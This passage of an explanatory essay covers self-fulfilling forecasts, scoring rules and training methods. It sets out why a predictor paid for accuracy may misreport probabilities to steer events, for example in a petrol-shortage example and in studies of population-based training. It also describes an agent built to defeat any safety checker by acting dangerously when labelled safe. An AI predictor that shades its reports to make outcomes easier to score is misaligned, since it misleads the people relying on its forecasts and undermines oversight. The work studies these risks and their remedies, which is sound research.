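Calibration doesn't guarantee good outcomes either. In the epidemic example, the coin-tossing forecaster allows half the outbreaks to happen. A forecaster who always announced 100% would prevent all of them, even though the forecast would be wrong every time.

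### The person who does the opposite

The policy makers make forecasts false as a side effect of trying to prevent outbreaks. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a person who makes them false on purpose. He called people "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between their options. If the predictor announces that such a person will turn left, she turns right. Announcing a probability instead doesn't help. If she turns left whenever the announced chance of a left turn is 50% or less, and right otherwise, her reaction curve is the same as the one in the epidemic example.

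Scriven argued that even a secret prediction can fail. If the contrarian knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to do the same calculation, she can work out the prediction and do something else, so the predictor's information can't have implied a correct prediction. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." It doesn't help the predictor to expect this and reverse his forecast, because she can duplicate the reversal.

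Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The predictor and the contrarian each have to work through the other's calculation, and Scriven assumed that both could finish.

Suppose the contrarian has time for a million steps of calculation. A predictor with time for several million can follow her whole calculation, see what she chooses when her time runs out, and write it down. She can't repeat his work in a million steps, so she never learns the prediction. If she had more time than he did, she might escape prediction. For every contrarian there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict her, and for every predictor a contrarian with enough to escape him, but it doesn't follow that any contrarian could escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson add that unlimited time would not make Scriven's argument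 work, because if both had it, each might wait forever for the other to finish.

Their reply holds only for predictions that stay secret. Once the predictor announces his answer, the contrarian can defy it without calculating anything. The encyclopedia entry *self prediction* suggests that the predictor could work in a dungeon or on a distant planet, where he can't tell the contrarian his prediction in time. It also points out that the argument isn't limited to humans, since a simple machine could be the contrarian.

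An oracle can't avoid this problem by keeping its forecasts secret, because people consult it to hear them. Scriven's contrarian shows that an oracle can't publish a correct forecast about somebody who is determined and able to defy it. But most people don't fit that description. Few of the bank's depositors, for example, would give up their savings to prove a forecast wrong.

### Programs that contradict their predictors

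A computer program can be written so that it always does the opposite of what is predicted. Computer scientists use such programs in proofs, called diagonal arguments, that no general method can answer certain questions. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents.

Suppose a developer has a predictor that reads the full description of any agent, always finishes, and labels the agent safe or unsafe. Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that contains a copy of the predictor and can read its own description. A standard theorem shows that such an agent is possible. The agent runs the predictor on itself, then runs a dangerous program if the label is "safe" and only a harmless one if the label is "unsafe", so the predictor is wrong either way. Like Scriven's contrarian, the agent calculates the prediction itself,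 so nobody has to tell the agent what it is.

So every predictor of this kind misjudges at least one agent. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar limit for methods that certify agents as safe. Any method that never certifies an unsafe agent also fails to certify some safe agent.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof constructs one troublesome agent for each predictor and does not show that such agents are common. The developer can also still choose which kind of error to risk. If the predictor labels every doubtful agent unsafe, the troublesome agent will behave safely, and the developer loses a usable agent but avoids harm. Franco and Gershenson object that testing only a limited collection of agents moves the difficulty to deciding which agents belong in it. That is a serious problem for a developer who wants to classify every agent correctly, but less so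 for one willing to reject many safe agents.

Real agents also have limited memory and running time. If danger is defined in a way that a computer can check, a predictor can simulate such an agent until it stops or starts repeating itself. This fits Lewis and Richardson's point that a predictor can succeed if it has enough computing power compared with its subject. But the simulation can take far too long. Franco and Gershenson show that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

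### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An oracle faces a similar regress even when nobody wants to prove it wrong. To predict a bank run, it has to predict what depositors will do after reading its answer, so it needs that answer as an input before it has produced it. If it simulates itself to get the answer, the simulated oracle has to simulate itself too, and the calculation never ends.

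If the oracle knows the reaction curve, it can avoid the regress by solving the equation f(p) = p. This is harder when the people it is predicting are also trying to predict others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) illustrates the problem with a scene from *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering, as Holmes and Moriarty do, what his opponent expects him to think.

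*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives a consistent way to answer such questions. The word "oracle" has a different meaning here. In the theory of computation, it is an imaginary device that immediately answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines a reflective oracle by how it answers one type of question: whether a given program, run on a given input, prints 1 with probability above a given threshold p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

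Random answers are enough to handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own chance of printing 1 is above 50%, then prints 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. If the chance were above 50%, the oracle would always return yes and the program would never print 1. If it were below 50%, the oracle would always return no and the program would always print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the chance must be exactly 50%. The oracle can then return yes half the time, which makes the program print 1 half the time.

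The policy makers could likewise ask a reflective oracle whether the chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and impose distancing if the answer is yes. When they asked, the chance would be exactly 50%. But the oracle's answer would not stay true after they heard it, because a yes would lead to no outbreak and a no would lead to a certain one. The method also depends on hiding the number from the policy makers. If they learned that the chance was 50% and still acted only above 50%, an outbreak would be certain.

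Reflective oracles therefore let agents reason consistently about other agents, but they don't give the policy makers an answer that stays true once they hear it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show that rational agents who model one another with such an oracle will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The oracle's random answers supply any randomness the agents need. If Holmes and Moriarty have two equally good stations to choose from, each picks one at random, and neither gains by thinking further ahead.

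In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster reach a related result using an algorithm rather than an imaginary device. In their model, people play a game repeatedly and choose their moves in response to a public forecast of how everyone will play. The algorithm makes these forecasts and satisfies a weak form of calibration. Over time, the forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium.

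Another diagonal argument shows that no real computer can be a perfect reflective oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's chance of answering yes, a contrarian program could do so too, instead of asking the oracle and getting a random answer. It could then always do the opposite of the likelier answer, which would make the oracle wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't be used to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, even though it answers questions about what programs print. It also proves that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", which means a computer can make guesses that get ever closer to the oracle's answers, but in general can't tell when a guess is close enough to use.

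## Does paying a predictor for accuracy make it honest?

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, rewarding the predictor with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score generally isn't enough to make it give a self-consistent answer, even if one exists.

Suppose a predictor knows the reaction curve and announces whatever gives it the best expected Brier score. If it announces p, the real chance of the event becomes q = f(p), and its expected loss is

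(p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q = f(p).

The formula is the same as in the rain example, except that q now depends on the announcement. The squared gap, (p − q)², is zero for a self-consistent answer. But the predictor can now also reduce the unpredictability, q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the event is as uncertain as a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. The Brier score therefore rewards the predictor both for matching the real chance and for pushing it towards 0% or 100%.

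### The town that might run out of petrol

Suppose a town has a 20% chance of running out of petrol if the announced risk is 0%, and every 10 points of announced risk add 5 points of real risk because drivers rush to fill their tanks. The reaction curve is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only self-consistent answer is 40%.

| Announced chance | Real chance | Error, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
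|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

For this curve the formula simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the predictor does best by announcing a 0% chance of a shortage, even though its own correct estimate is 20%.

The false answer halves the risk of a shortage, which the town might welcome. But the predictor gains because the event is easier to predict, not because petrol stations stay full. If the curve were 10 points higher, at f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-consistent answer would be 60% and the expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1p. The predictor would then announce that a shortage was certain, and panic buying would raise the real chance to 80%.

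### Why a small lie pays

A predictor that announces a 40% chance of a petrol shortage then has a stake in the outcome. It will lose 0.36 if the petrol runs out and 0.16 if it doesn't, so its score is better by 0.20 if there is no shortage. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post by the team behind the bank run example, compares this with a trader who owns securities that pay a dollar if some event happens. She might buy a few more at a loss if the purchase made the event more likely, because the securities she already owns would then be worth more.

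If the predictor lowers its announcement from 40% to 39%, the real chance falls to 39.5%. The half-point gap adds 0.000025 to its penalty, but the shortage is now easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.001025, 41 times as much. The penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, so a very small lie adds almost nothing, while the gain from steering the outcome shrinks only in proportion to the lie.

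A self-consistent answer strictly between 0% and 100% can therefore score best only if a small change in the announcement has no effect on the event, or if the predictor would get the same score whether or not the event happened. Under the Brier score, the second condition holds only at 50%, which was the self-consistent answer for the bridge with the traffic forecast. If the bridge were a little quieter, with f(p) = 0.64 − 0.6p, the self-consistent answer would be 40%, but the best-scoring answer would be about 43%. This exaggerated warning would deter enough drivers to bring the real chance down to 38%.

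Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to every smooth, strictly proper score, meaning one for which honesty is the only way to get the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. If the reaction curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best report is both self-consistent and strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. The best report can be self-consistent at 0% or 100%, but this is not reassuring. If announcing 100% made a shortage certain, the predictor would have zero loss and be perfectly truthful, yet it would have influenced the outcome as much as possible.

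Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had reached a similar conclusion in a narrower model. When the real chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, a score-maximising expert gives forecasts that are too high above 50% and too low below it. Chan also considers near-certain forecasts that pull the real chance back towards 50%, as when a sure winner's supporters don't bother to vote. The expert then moves its forecasts towards 50%. This result is harder to interpret, because Chan counts a report as honest only if it states what the chance was before anyone heard the forecast. In that model, announcing an original chance of 90% would lower the real chance to about 64%, so some of the expert's move towards 50% makes the forecast more accurate.

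### The bank run again

The bank has three self-consistent answers, so the score also affects which of them a predictor would favour.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

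Of the three truthful answers, 10% and 90% tie for the highest expected score, and 60% scores far lower. No strictly proper score could make 60% the best of the three. If a forecaster always said 60%, her expected score would change linearly with the real chance, so it would be at least as high at either 10% or 90% as at 60%. Reporting that real chance honestly would earn her a higher score still.

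Neither of the tied answers has the lowest expected loss, however. A predictor that announces that a run is certain has an expected loss of only 0.054. Its announcement is off by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes the bank more predictable, and it makes a run more likely than any other announcement would.

### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on both the reaction curve and the score. Let G(p) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the real chance is p, with higher scores now being better. The slope of G, g(p), is the forecaster's stake after announcing p, which is her score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't. The curvature, g′(p), determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows.

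Any proper score can be written in terms of G and g, and a predictor that announces p expects to receive

G(p) + g(p) × (f(p) − p).

At a best report strictly between 0% and 100%, a tiny change in the announcement must gain nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) ÷ g′(p).

The error therefore equals the steepness of the reaction multiplied by the steepness of the score, divided by the curvature of the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this quantity is an upper limit on the error for any number of outcomes, even when the best report is 0% or 100%.

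For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p − 1 and g′(p) is 2, so the error is the slope of the reaction times the report's distance from 50%, and it can't exceed half the slope. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It limits the error further, to about 0.22 times the slope. In the petrol example, a predictor with the logarithmic score would announce about 18%, and the real chance would be about 29%. It would never announce 0%, because its loss would be infinite if the petrol then ran out.

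The formula can also be applied roughly to a real warning system. The estimate from Wisconsin's dropout warnings converted to a slope of about −0.4. If that slope held for all forecasts, a predictor that accounted for it and maximised its Brier score might announce a 25% risk that a student won't graduate on time, when the real risk after the warning would be 15%. Here the exaggeration would help the student. But the estimate was also compatible with a slope of zero, and then exaggerating would not raise the predictor's score.

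A predictor can steer the outcome a long way while making only a small error. Suppose f(p) = 0.03 + 0.95p, so that the real chance follows the announcement almost exactly. The only self-consistent answer is 60%, with an expected loss of 0.24. If the predictor announces 100%, the real chance becomes 98% and the expected loss falls to 0.02. An auditor would find an error of two percentage points, although the predictor has raised the chance of the event by 38 points compared with the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper score, there are curves for which the best report is almost 100 points from the only self-consistent answer. All of these curves have slopes close to 1. With gentler slopes, the distance is at most the limit on the error divided by one minus the steepest slope.

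### Scores that keep the error small

A designer who can choose the score can try to make its curvature large compared with its steepness. Setting g(p) = e^(Kp), for some constant K, does this for every p, because g′(p) is then K times g(p). The error is then at most the steepest slope of the reaction divided by K. If the designer knows that the slope never exceeds 0.5, she can hold the error to one percentage point by choosing K = 50. In the petrol example, the predictor would then announce 42%, and the real chance would be 41%.

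The drawback of these scores is that the incentive to be accurate varies enormously with the real chance. With K = 50, misreporting by a given amount lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the real chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half, and more than 10^17 times as much at 90% as at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars to be careful near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. An AI trained with such a score might predict much worse in the range where mistakes barely lower its score. The earlier post calls these scores "relatively outlandish" and adds that numerical problems could make them hard to train on.

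A cleverer score can't avoid this entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for two outcomes, every score that guarantees a small error has incentives that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For slopes up to 0.5 and an error of a tenth of a point, their formula implies that the penalty for a small misreport must vary by a factor of more than 600 million between real chances of 25% and 75%. For an error of one point, their formula doesn't rule out a score much gentler than the exponential one.

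These scores also give the predictor a reason to prefer one outcome over the other. For the bank, K needs to be about 125 to keep the error within one percentage point. A predictor with that score would announce a 91% chance of a run, and this would be very nearly true. If the designer applied the same score to "no run" instead, the predictor would announce a run risk of about 9%, which would also be nearly true. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that for either of two outcomes, some strictly proper score rewards making it more likely. A designer can therefore choose which outcome the predictor steers toward, but she has to know which one she wants, and the predictor still chooses its answers for their effects.

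### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, even an extreme score can't make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given limit on how steeply people react, there is some error that no proper score can rule out.

An election with candidates A, B and C shows roughly why. Suppose the predictor's score improves as A's victory becomes more certain. The designer can impose a heavy penalty for exaggerating A's chances. But the predictor can also overstate B's chances and understate C's without changing A's, which might alarm A's supporters into voting. With only two outcomes, the predictor can't lie this way, because every false forecast is too high or too low for the same event.

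To deter sideways lies, the score would need strong curvature in that direction too. G can be pictured as a landscape above the triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines joining forecasts that give an honest predictor the same score. The penalty for moving sideways is large compared with the stake only where the contours bend sharply. The proof draws a circle in the middle of the triangle and finds a contour that goes around the circle and touches it. Because the contour has to go around the circle, it can't bend sharply where they touch. The penalty for a sideways lie is therefore small compared with the stake at that point, and the proof constructs a reaction that rewards the lie.

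The proof establishes a small error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and real probabilities. When people react only weakly, the error is about 1.3% of the steepness of their reaction. The theorem doesn't show how close to that limit a usable score could come.

### Errors in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports under an ordinary score, the Brier score, for many invented linear reactions to see how large the errors might be. With two outcomes and slopes up to 0.5, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit. A slope of 0.2 could produce an error of 10 percentage points. Above 0.5, the worst error shrank because the reaction curve approached the diagonal, on which every answer is true.

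They also generated 1,000 random reactions for events with five possible outcomes, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. The average distance between the announced and real probabilities was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The middle half of the distances fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The best reports were further from the self-consistent answer, at 0.15 on average.

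Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting. How common they would be elsewhere depends on how much influence a predictor has, because one that few people listened to would have less to gain from misreporting. The random reactions in the toy setting were fairly strong, with an average steepness of about 0.56 according to the line the researchers fitted to their results. The position of the self-consistent answer mattered somewhat more than the strength of the reaction, and errors tended to be larger when that answer was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances.

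### Paying only for the match

A commenter on the earlier post asked whether a score could give an honest forecaster the same expected reward whatever the real chance was, so that the forecaster would gain nothing by making the event more predictable. No strictly proper score for a single forecast can do this, because honesty is the only best policy only if G, the honest forecaster's expected reward, curves upwards. The commenter suggested that scoring forecasts in batches might work.

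Boeken and colleagues have since found a way to do this. Suppose the same forecast leads to several independent outcomes, such as the results of many patients who received the same prognosis. The scorer can use the spread of the outcomes to estimate how unpredictable they were, and remove that part of the loss. With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the method amounts to multiplying the two errors:

(p − y₁) × (p − y₂).

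If the outcomes are independent, the average of this product is exactly (p − q)². In the petrol example, with two independent towns that react in the same way, announcing 0% would give an expected loss of 0.04 and announcing 40% would give zero, so the predictor now does best by being honest. More outcomes would make the score less noisy, but two are enough to create the right incentive.

The method can't score a single bank run or election, because there is only one outcome to observe. It also depends on the outcomes being independent. If drivers in one town panic when they hear about queues in the other, the average product includes the covariance of the two outcomes, which measures how much they tend to happen together. The predictor could then gain by making the two outcomes less alike. Boeken and colleagues' proof requires a correct forecast to exist. If there are several correct forecasts,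 they all score zero, so the predictor no longer has a reason to favour either the bank's collapse or its survival.

Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and auditing its forecasts. The chance of failing an audit rises with the distance between the forecast and the honest probability, and failing brings a heavy penalty. Because the fee is flat, the expert has no stake in the outcome and does best by being honest. Audits are less effective when added to a strictly proper score. Higher penalties bring the best report closer to the honest one, but the two match only in special cases, such as a 50% chance, because a very small lie adds almost no risk of failing an audit.

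An audit cost could work for a financial institution whose documents investigators can subpoena. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose one on an algorithm, and that a false forecast may look just as plausible as a true one. To measure how far a forecast is from the honest probability, an auditor would already have to know that probability, which is what she is paying the predictor to tell her.

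### A predictor that compares the consequences

The formula for the expected loss is arithmetic, so it holds for any predictor, however its announcement was produced. The results about best reports assume a predictor that knows how people will react, compares the scores that different announcements would bring about, and picks the one that scores best. This assumption applies to Chan's results, to Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems about errors and special scores, and to their simulations, which calculated the best reports directly and did not train an AI. Boeken and colleagues assume the same about the forecasters that their method is meant to keep honest.

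The limits on the error also assume that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. In the epidemic example, where policy makers impose distancing only if the forecast is above 50%, a predictor scored with the Brier score would announce 50%. The policy makers would do nothing, the outbreak would be certain, and the predictor's loss would be 0.25. Announcing 51% would have prevented the outbreak, but the predictor's loss would have been 0.26.

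A predictor that believed its announcements had no influence would have no reason to steer the outcome, although its answers could still turn out false once people had read them. Another kind might know that people react, but treat the real chance as fixed each time it adjusted its answer, as the newspaper did when it kept correcting its forecast of a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning procedures of this kind settle on or near self-consistent answers under suitable conditions, even though these predictors are rewarded with the same scores.

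## Does training teach a predictor to steer the outcome?

Developers usually train a predictor by adjusting it in light of what happened, rather than telling it to look for the answer with the best score. Whether it learns to steer the outcome depends on how the training procedure makes those adjustments. With the same scoring rule and the same events, one procedure can produce a truthful predictor and another a predictor that steers.

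The town that might run out of petrol shows this. Suppose it ran out in 20% of months before anyone published forecasts, and its chance of a shortage is now 20% plus half of whatever probability the predictor announces. The only self-consistent answer is 40%, but announcing 0% gives the best expected Brier score.

| How the developers train the predictor | Final answer | Real chance | Expected loss |
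|---|---|---|---|
| Fit it once to the old records | 20% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Keep refitting it to the newest records | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Correct it a little after each outcome, ignoring its own effect | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Run many predictors and keep those that score best | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

Answering 40% is performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting records would not change the answer. Answering 0% is performatively optimal, meaning no other answer has a better expected score after accounting for each answer's effect on the outcome.

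A predictor trained once on old records has had no chance to learn to steer the outcome, because its predictions couldn't change those records. But its answer becomes wrong as soon as people read it.

### Retraining on the predictor's own results

If the developers refit the predictor to data from the months after its first forecast, it will forecast 30%. The real chance then rises to 35%, so the next version forecasts 35%, and later ones forecast 37.5% and 38.8%. Each refit halves the gap between the forecast and 40%, and after five refits the gap is less than one point.

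Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Performative Prediction* that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. "Strongly convex" means that the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, so each refit has one best answer. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, the theorem requires the slope of the reaction curve to stay between −1 and 1.

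Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. In one of the paper's examples, a model outputs a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a small fraction of that number, and the loss is proportional to the number times the outcome. If the model outputs 1, the outcome is positive, so retraining moves the output to −1 to minimize the loss. The outcome then turns negative, and retraining moves the output back to 1. This cycle never ends, however weakly the outcome reacts, because the loss has no curvature to limit how far the model moves.

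Much of this research treats the stable answer as second best. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can have a much higher loss than optimal ones, and they develop algorithms that minimise the loss directly, taking into account the model's own effect on outcomes. That makes sense for a company whose loss measures something it wants to reduce. But training an oracle this way would reward steering, because the algorithm can reduce the loss by changing the events being predicted.

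An example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows what the optimal model does. Suppose that without a model, half of a lender's customers have a 60% chance of repaying and the other half have a 40% chance. Each point by which the model's forecast differs from 50% moves the real chance a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model announces 63.3% and 36.7%, and both figures are right. The optimal model announces 70% and 30%, although the real chances become 65% and 35%, because exaggerating pushes the two groups apart and makes both easier to predict. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, an optimal model need not be the best model even for the data it brings about. Here, announcing 65% and 35% would have given a lower prediction loss on the same outcomes.

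### Correcting the answer or trying out answers

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes many small corrections instead of refitting the whole model. After each outcome, the computer works out which small change to the predictor would have reduced the loss on that outcome. If the predictor announced p and the outcome was y (1 for a shortage, 0 for none), the Brier loss is (p − y)², and it changes with p at the rate 2(p − y). Averaged over many months with the same announcement, that is

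2(p − f(p)).

This is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low, so the corrections push the forecast towards the current real chance. They cancel out only when f(p) = p. The calculation leaves out the fact that a different announcement would have led to different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such corrections bring the forecast to a self-consistent answer if it starts close enough to that answer and people's reaction there is weak enough.

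A calculation that included the predictor's own effect would change the forecast differently from ordinary gradient descent. In the petrol example, the full expected loss always falls as the forecast p falls, so the full calculation lowers the forecast until it reaches 0%. Ordinary gradient descent raises an announced forecast of 20%, because shortages are then happening 30% of the time, and stops correcting at 40%.

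Developers can end up with the full calculation without knowing the reaction curve if they train the predictor by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. One common method, the policy gradient, varies the predictor's answers at random and makes the answers that scored well more likely. Another, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the score that follows each possible answer, so that the predictor can give the answer with the highest estimate. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, both methods therefore favour performatively optimal answers. In the petrol town, low announcements lead to better scores, so the predictor learns to steer the outcome by making them, without representing drivers, queues or its own influence.

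The same split appears in how researchers measure a learner's regret, the amount by which it did worse than the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues hold the outcomes fixed and compare the predictor with an expert who knows their real chances. A predictor that always announces 0% then has a regret of 0.04 a month, because an expert facing the same 20% chance of a shortage would have announced 20%. A predictor that always announces 40% has no regret, because its forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average gap between announced and real probabilities does. Other researchers let the outcomes change with the alternative forecast. On that measure, the 0% predictor has no regret and the truthful predictor has a regret of 0.04, because announcing 0% would have scored better.

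A predictor that ignores its own effect can still end up at the most predictable outcome. Suppose a program announces each morning that a share price will rise or fall, choosing at random in proportion to how often each has happened before. Traders act on the announcements, so the price always falls after the program announces a fall, but it rises only nine times in ten after the program announces a rise. If the program starts by announcing falls half the time, falls happen 55% of the time. Once it announces them 55% of the time, they happen 59.5% of the time, and in the end it announces only falls. A steering program would also have picked this announcement, because it makes itself true most reliably.

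### The same bank with different predictors

The bank has three self-consistent answers, 10%, 60% and 90%, and it is most predictable after an announcement of 100%. The bank's future therefore depends on how the predictor is designed.

A predictor that ignores its influence might announce the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Its forecast will end up near 10% or near 90%, depending on luck in the early records. Nobody chose the result, but 90% would still be bad for the depositors.

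A trial-and-error predictor tries every answer on its menu many times and then sticks to the one with the lowest average loss. If the menu is 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the answers of 10% and 90% tie for the lowest loss, and which one the predictor picks depends on chance differences in the trials. If the menu also includes 0% and 100%, the predictor settles on 100%, with a loss of 0.054.

Allowing the predictor more answers also gives it more ways to score well without predicting correctly. Suppose that announcing exactly 97% crashes the software that records outcomes, which then logs a bank run every time, whatever happens to the bank. The expected loss for that answer is only 0.0009. A predictor that can announce only multiples of ten never triggers the fault, but one that tries every whole percentage will trigger it and announce 97% from then on. Nothing steers the averaging predictor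 toward 97%, because it follows the outcomes and doesn't compare scores. Restricting the answers prevents this kind of failure only if none of the remaining answers triggers a similar fault.

The loss can mislead the developers. As they retrain the petrol predictor, its answers become truer, but its expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.24. A team that watched only the loss might think training was making the predictor worse and go back to an earlier version, in which case the team itself would be selecting for steering.

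### Keeping the predictors that score best

Suppose a company runs one predictor of petrol shortages in each of 100 similar towns. Every year it replaces the worst scorers with copies of the best and makes small random changes to all of them. Predictors that happen to announce lower risks have calmer towns and better scores, so the company copies them, and over the years the forecasts drift towards 0%. This could happen even if each predictor were just a fixed number on a card.

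The result would be different if all 100 predictors made forecasts for the same town and the company published only one forecast. All would be scored on the same outcomes, so the one closest to the real chance would score best. If the published forecast was 0%, shortages would happen 20% of the time and a predictor that forecast 20% would win. Publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 30%, so a predictor that forecast 30% would win next. Repeated selection would lead to 40%, as retraining does. Selection rewards steering only when a predictor's influence improves its own score but not its rivals' scores.

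In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection could teach learners to steer when they otherwise would not. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as learning speed.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each in any single round is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting just over 0.5 would cut the average squared error from 2 to about 1.25. Programs trained only with gradient descent almost never did this, but programs trained with population-based training often did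 when the populations were large.

In the other test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperated would average 0 points a round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current round, so they should have defected. Without selection they did, but with selection many learned to cooperate. This failure was more common when selection happened more often and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

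Krueger and colleagues expected selection to have this effect when it took place every few rounds, because earlier moves would have had time to pay off. But learners also cooperated when selection took place after every round. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so selection favours it because it is receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation.

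To check this explanation, they ran Q-learning without selection and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5. It therefore credited its current move with a reward that its previous move had earned. The model in the game of two boxes made a similar mistake when it treated its own choice as evidence about where the prize was. So setting a learner to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee that it will act only for immediate reward.

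### Taking away the benefit

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one inherits the results of another's moves. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection, although with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

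The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news site, where a small neural network predicted which topic each visitor would click on and put it at the top of the page. Seeing a topic at the top always increased the visitor's interest in it, and types of visitor who disliked what they saw came back less often. The site's audience therefore changed with or without selection. With 20 networks and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor was left.

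Greater accuracy alone might make networks change their audience more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks with the same accuracy. Networks under selection changed the audience more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the opportunity to influence their audience. All three environments were small and designed to reward influence, so the results show that selection can teach a predictor to steer, but not how often it does so in real products.

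Giving each predictor only a small share of the published forecast also reduces the benefit. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market that publishes a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and prove that a trader's error shrinks in proportion to their weight. If ten equally weighted traders forecast the petrol shortage and are paid by the Brier score, each does best to announce about 39%, whereas a lone forecaster would announce 0%. One trader with a large weight could still distort the average.

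### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to predict through something like gradient descent. The characters discuss whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. One engineer argues that the machine's answer to a question is the same as what it expects to observe. On this view, the probability of the observation given the prediction is the probability of an event given itself, which is 1.

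John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) offered a prize for showing what could go wrong with a machine that had no concept of itself. Its model of the world might include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat this like any other object. Maxwell argued that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling answers, because a prediction isn't available to it until it has finished working it out.

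Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the machine, he argued, it has to model how it makes predictions. Reusing the machinery that already makes its predictions would be simpler than storing a second copy, and a machine that did so would in effect have identified itself. Maxwell replied that a program doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

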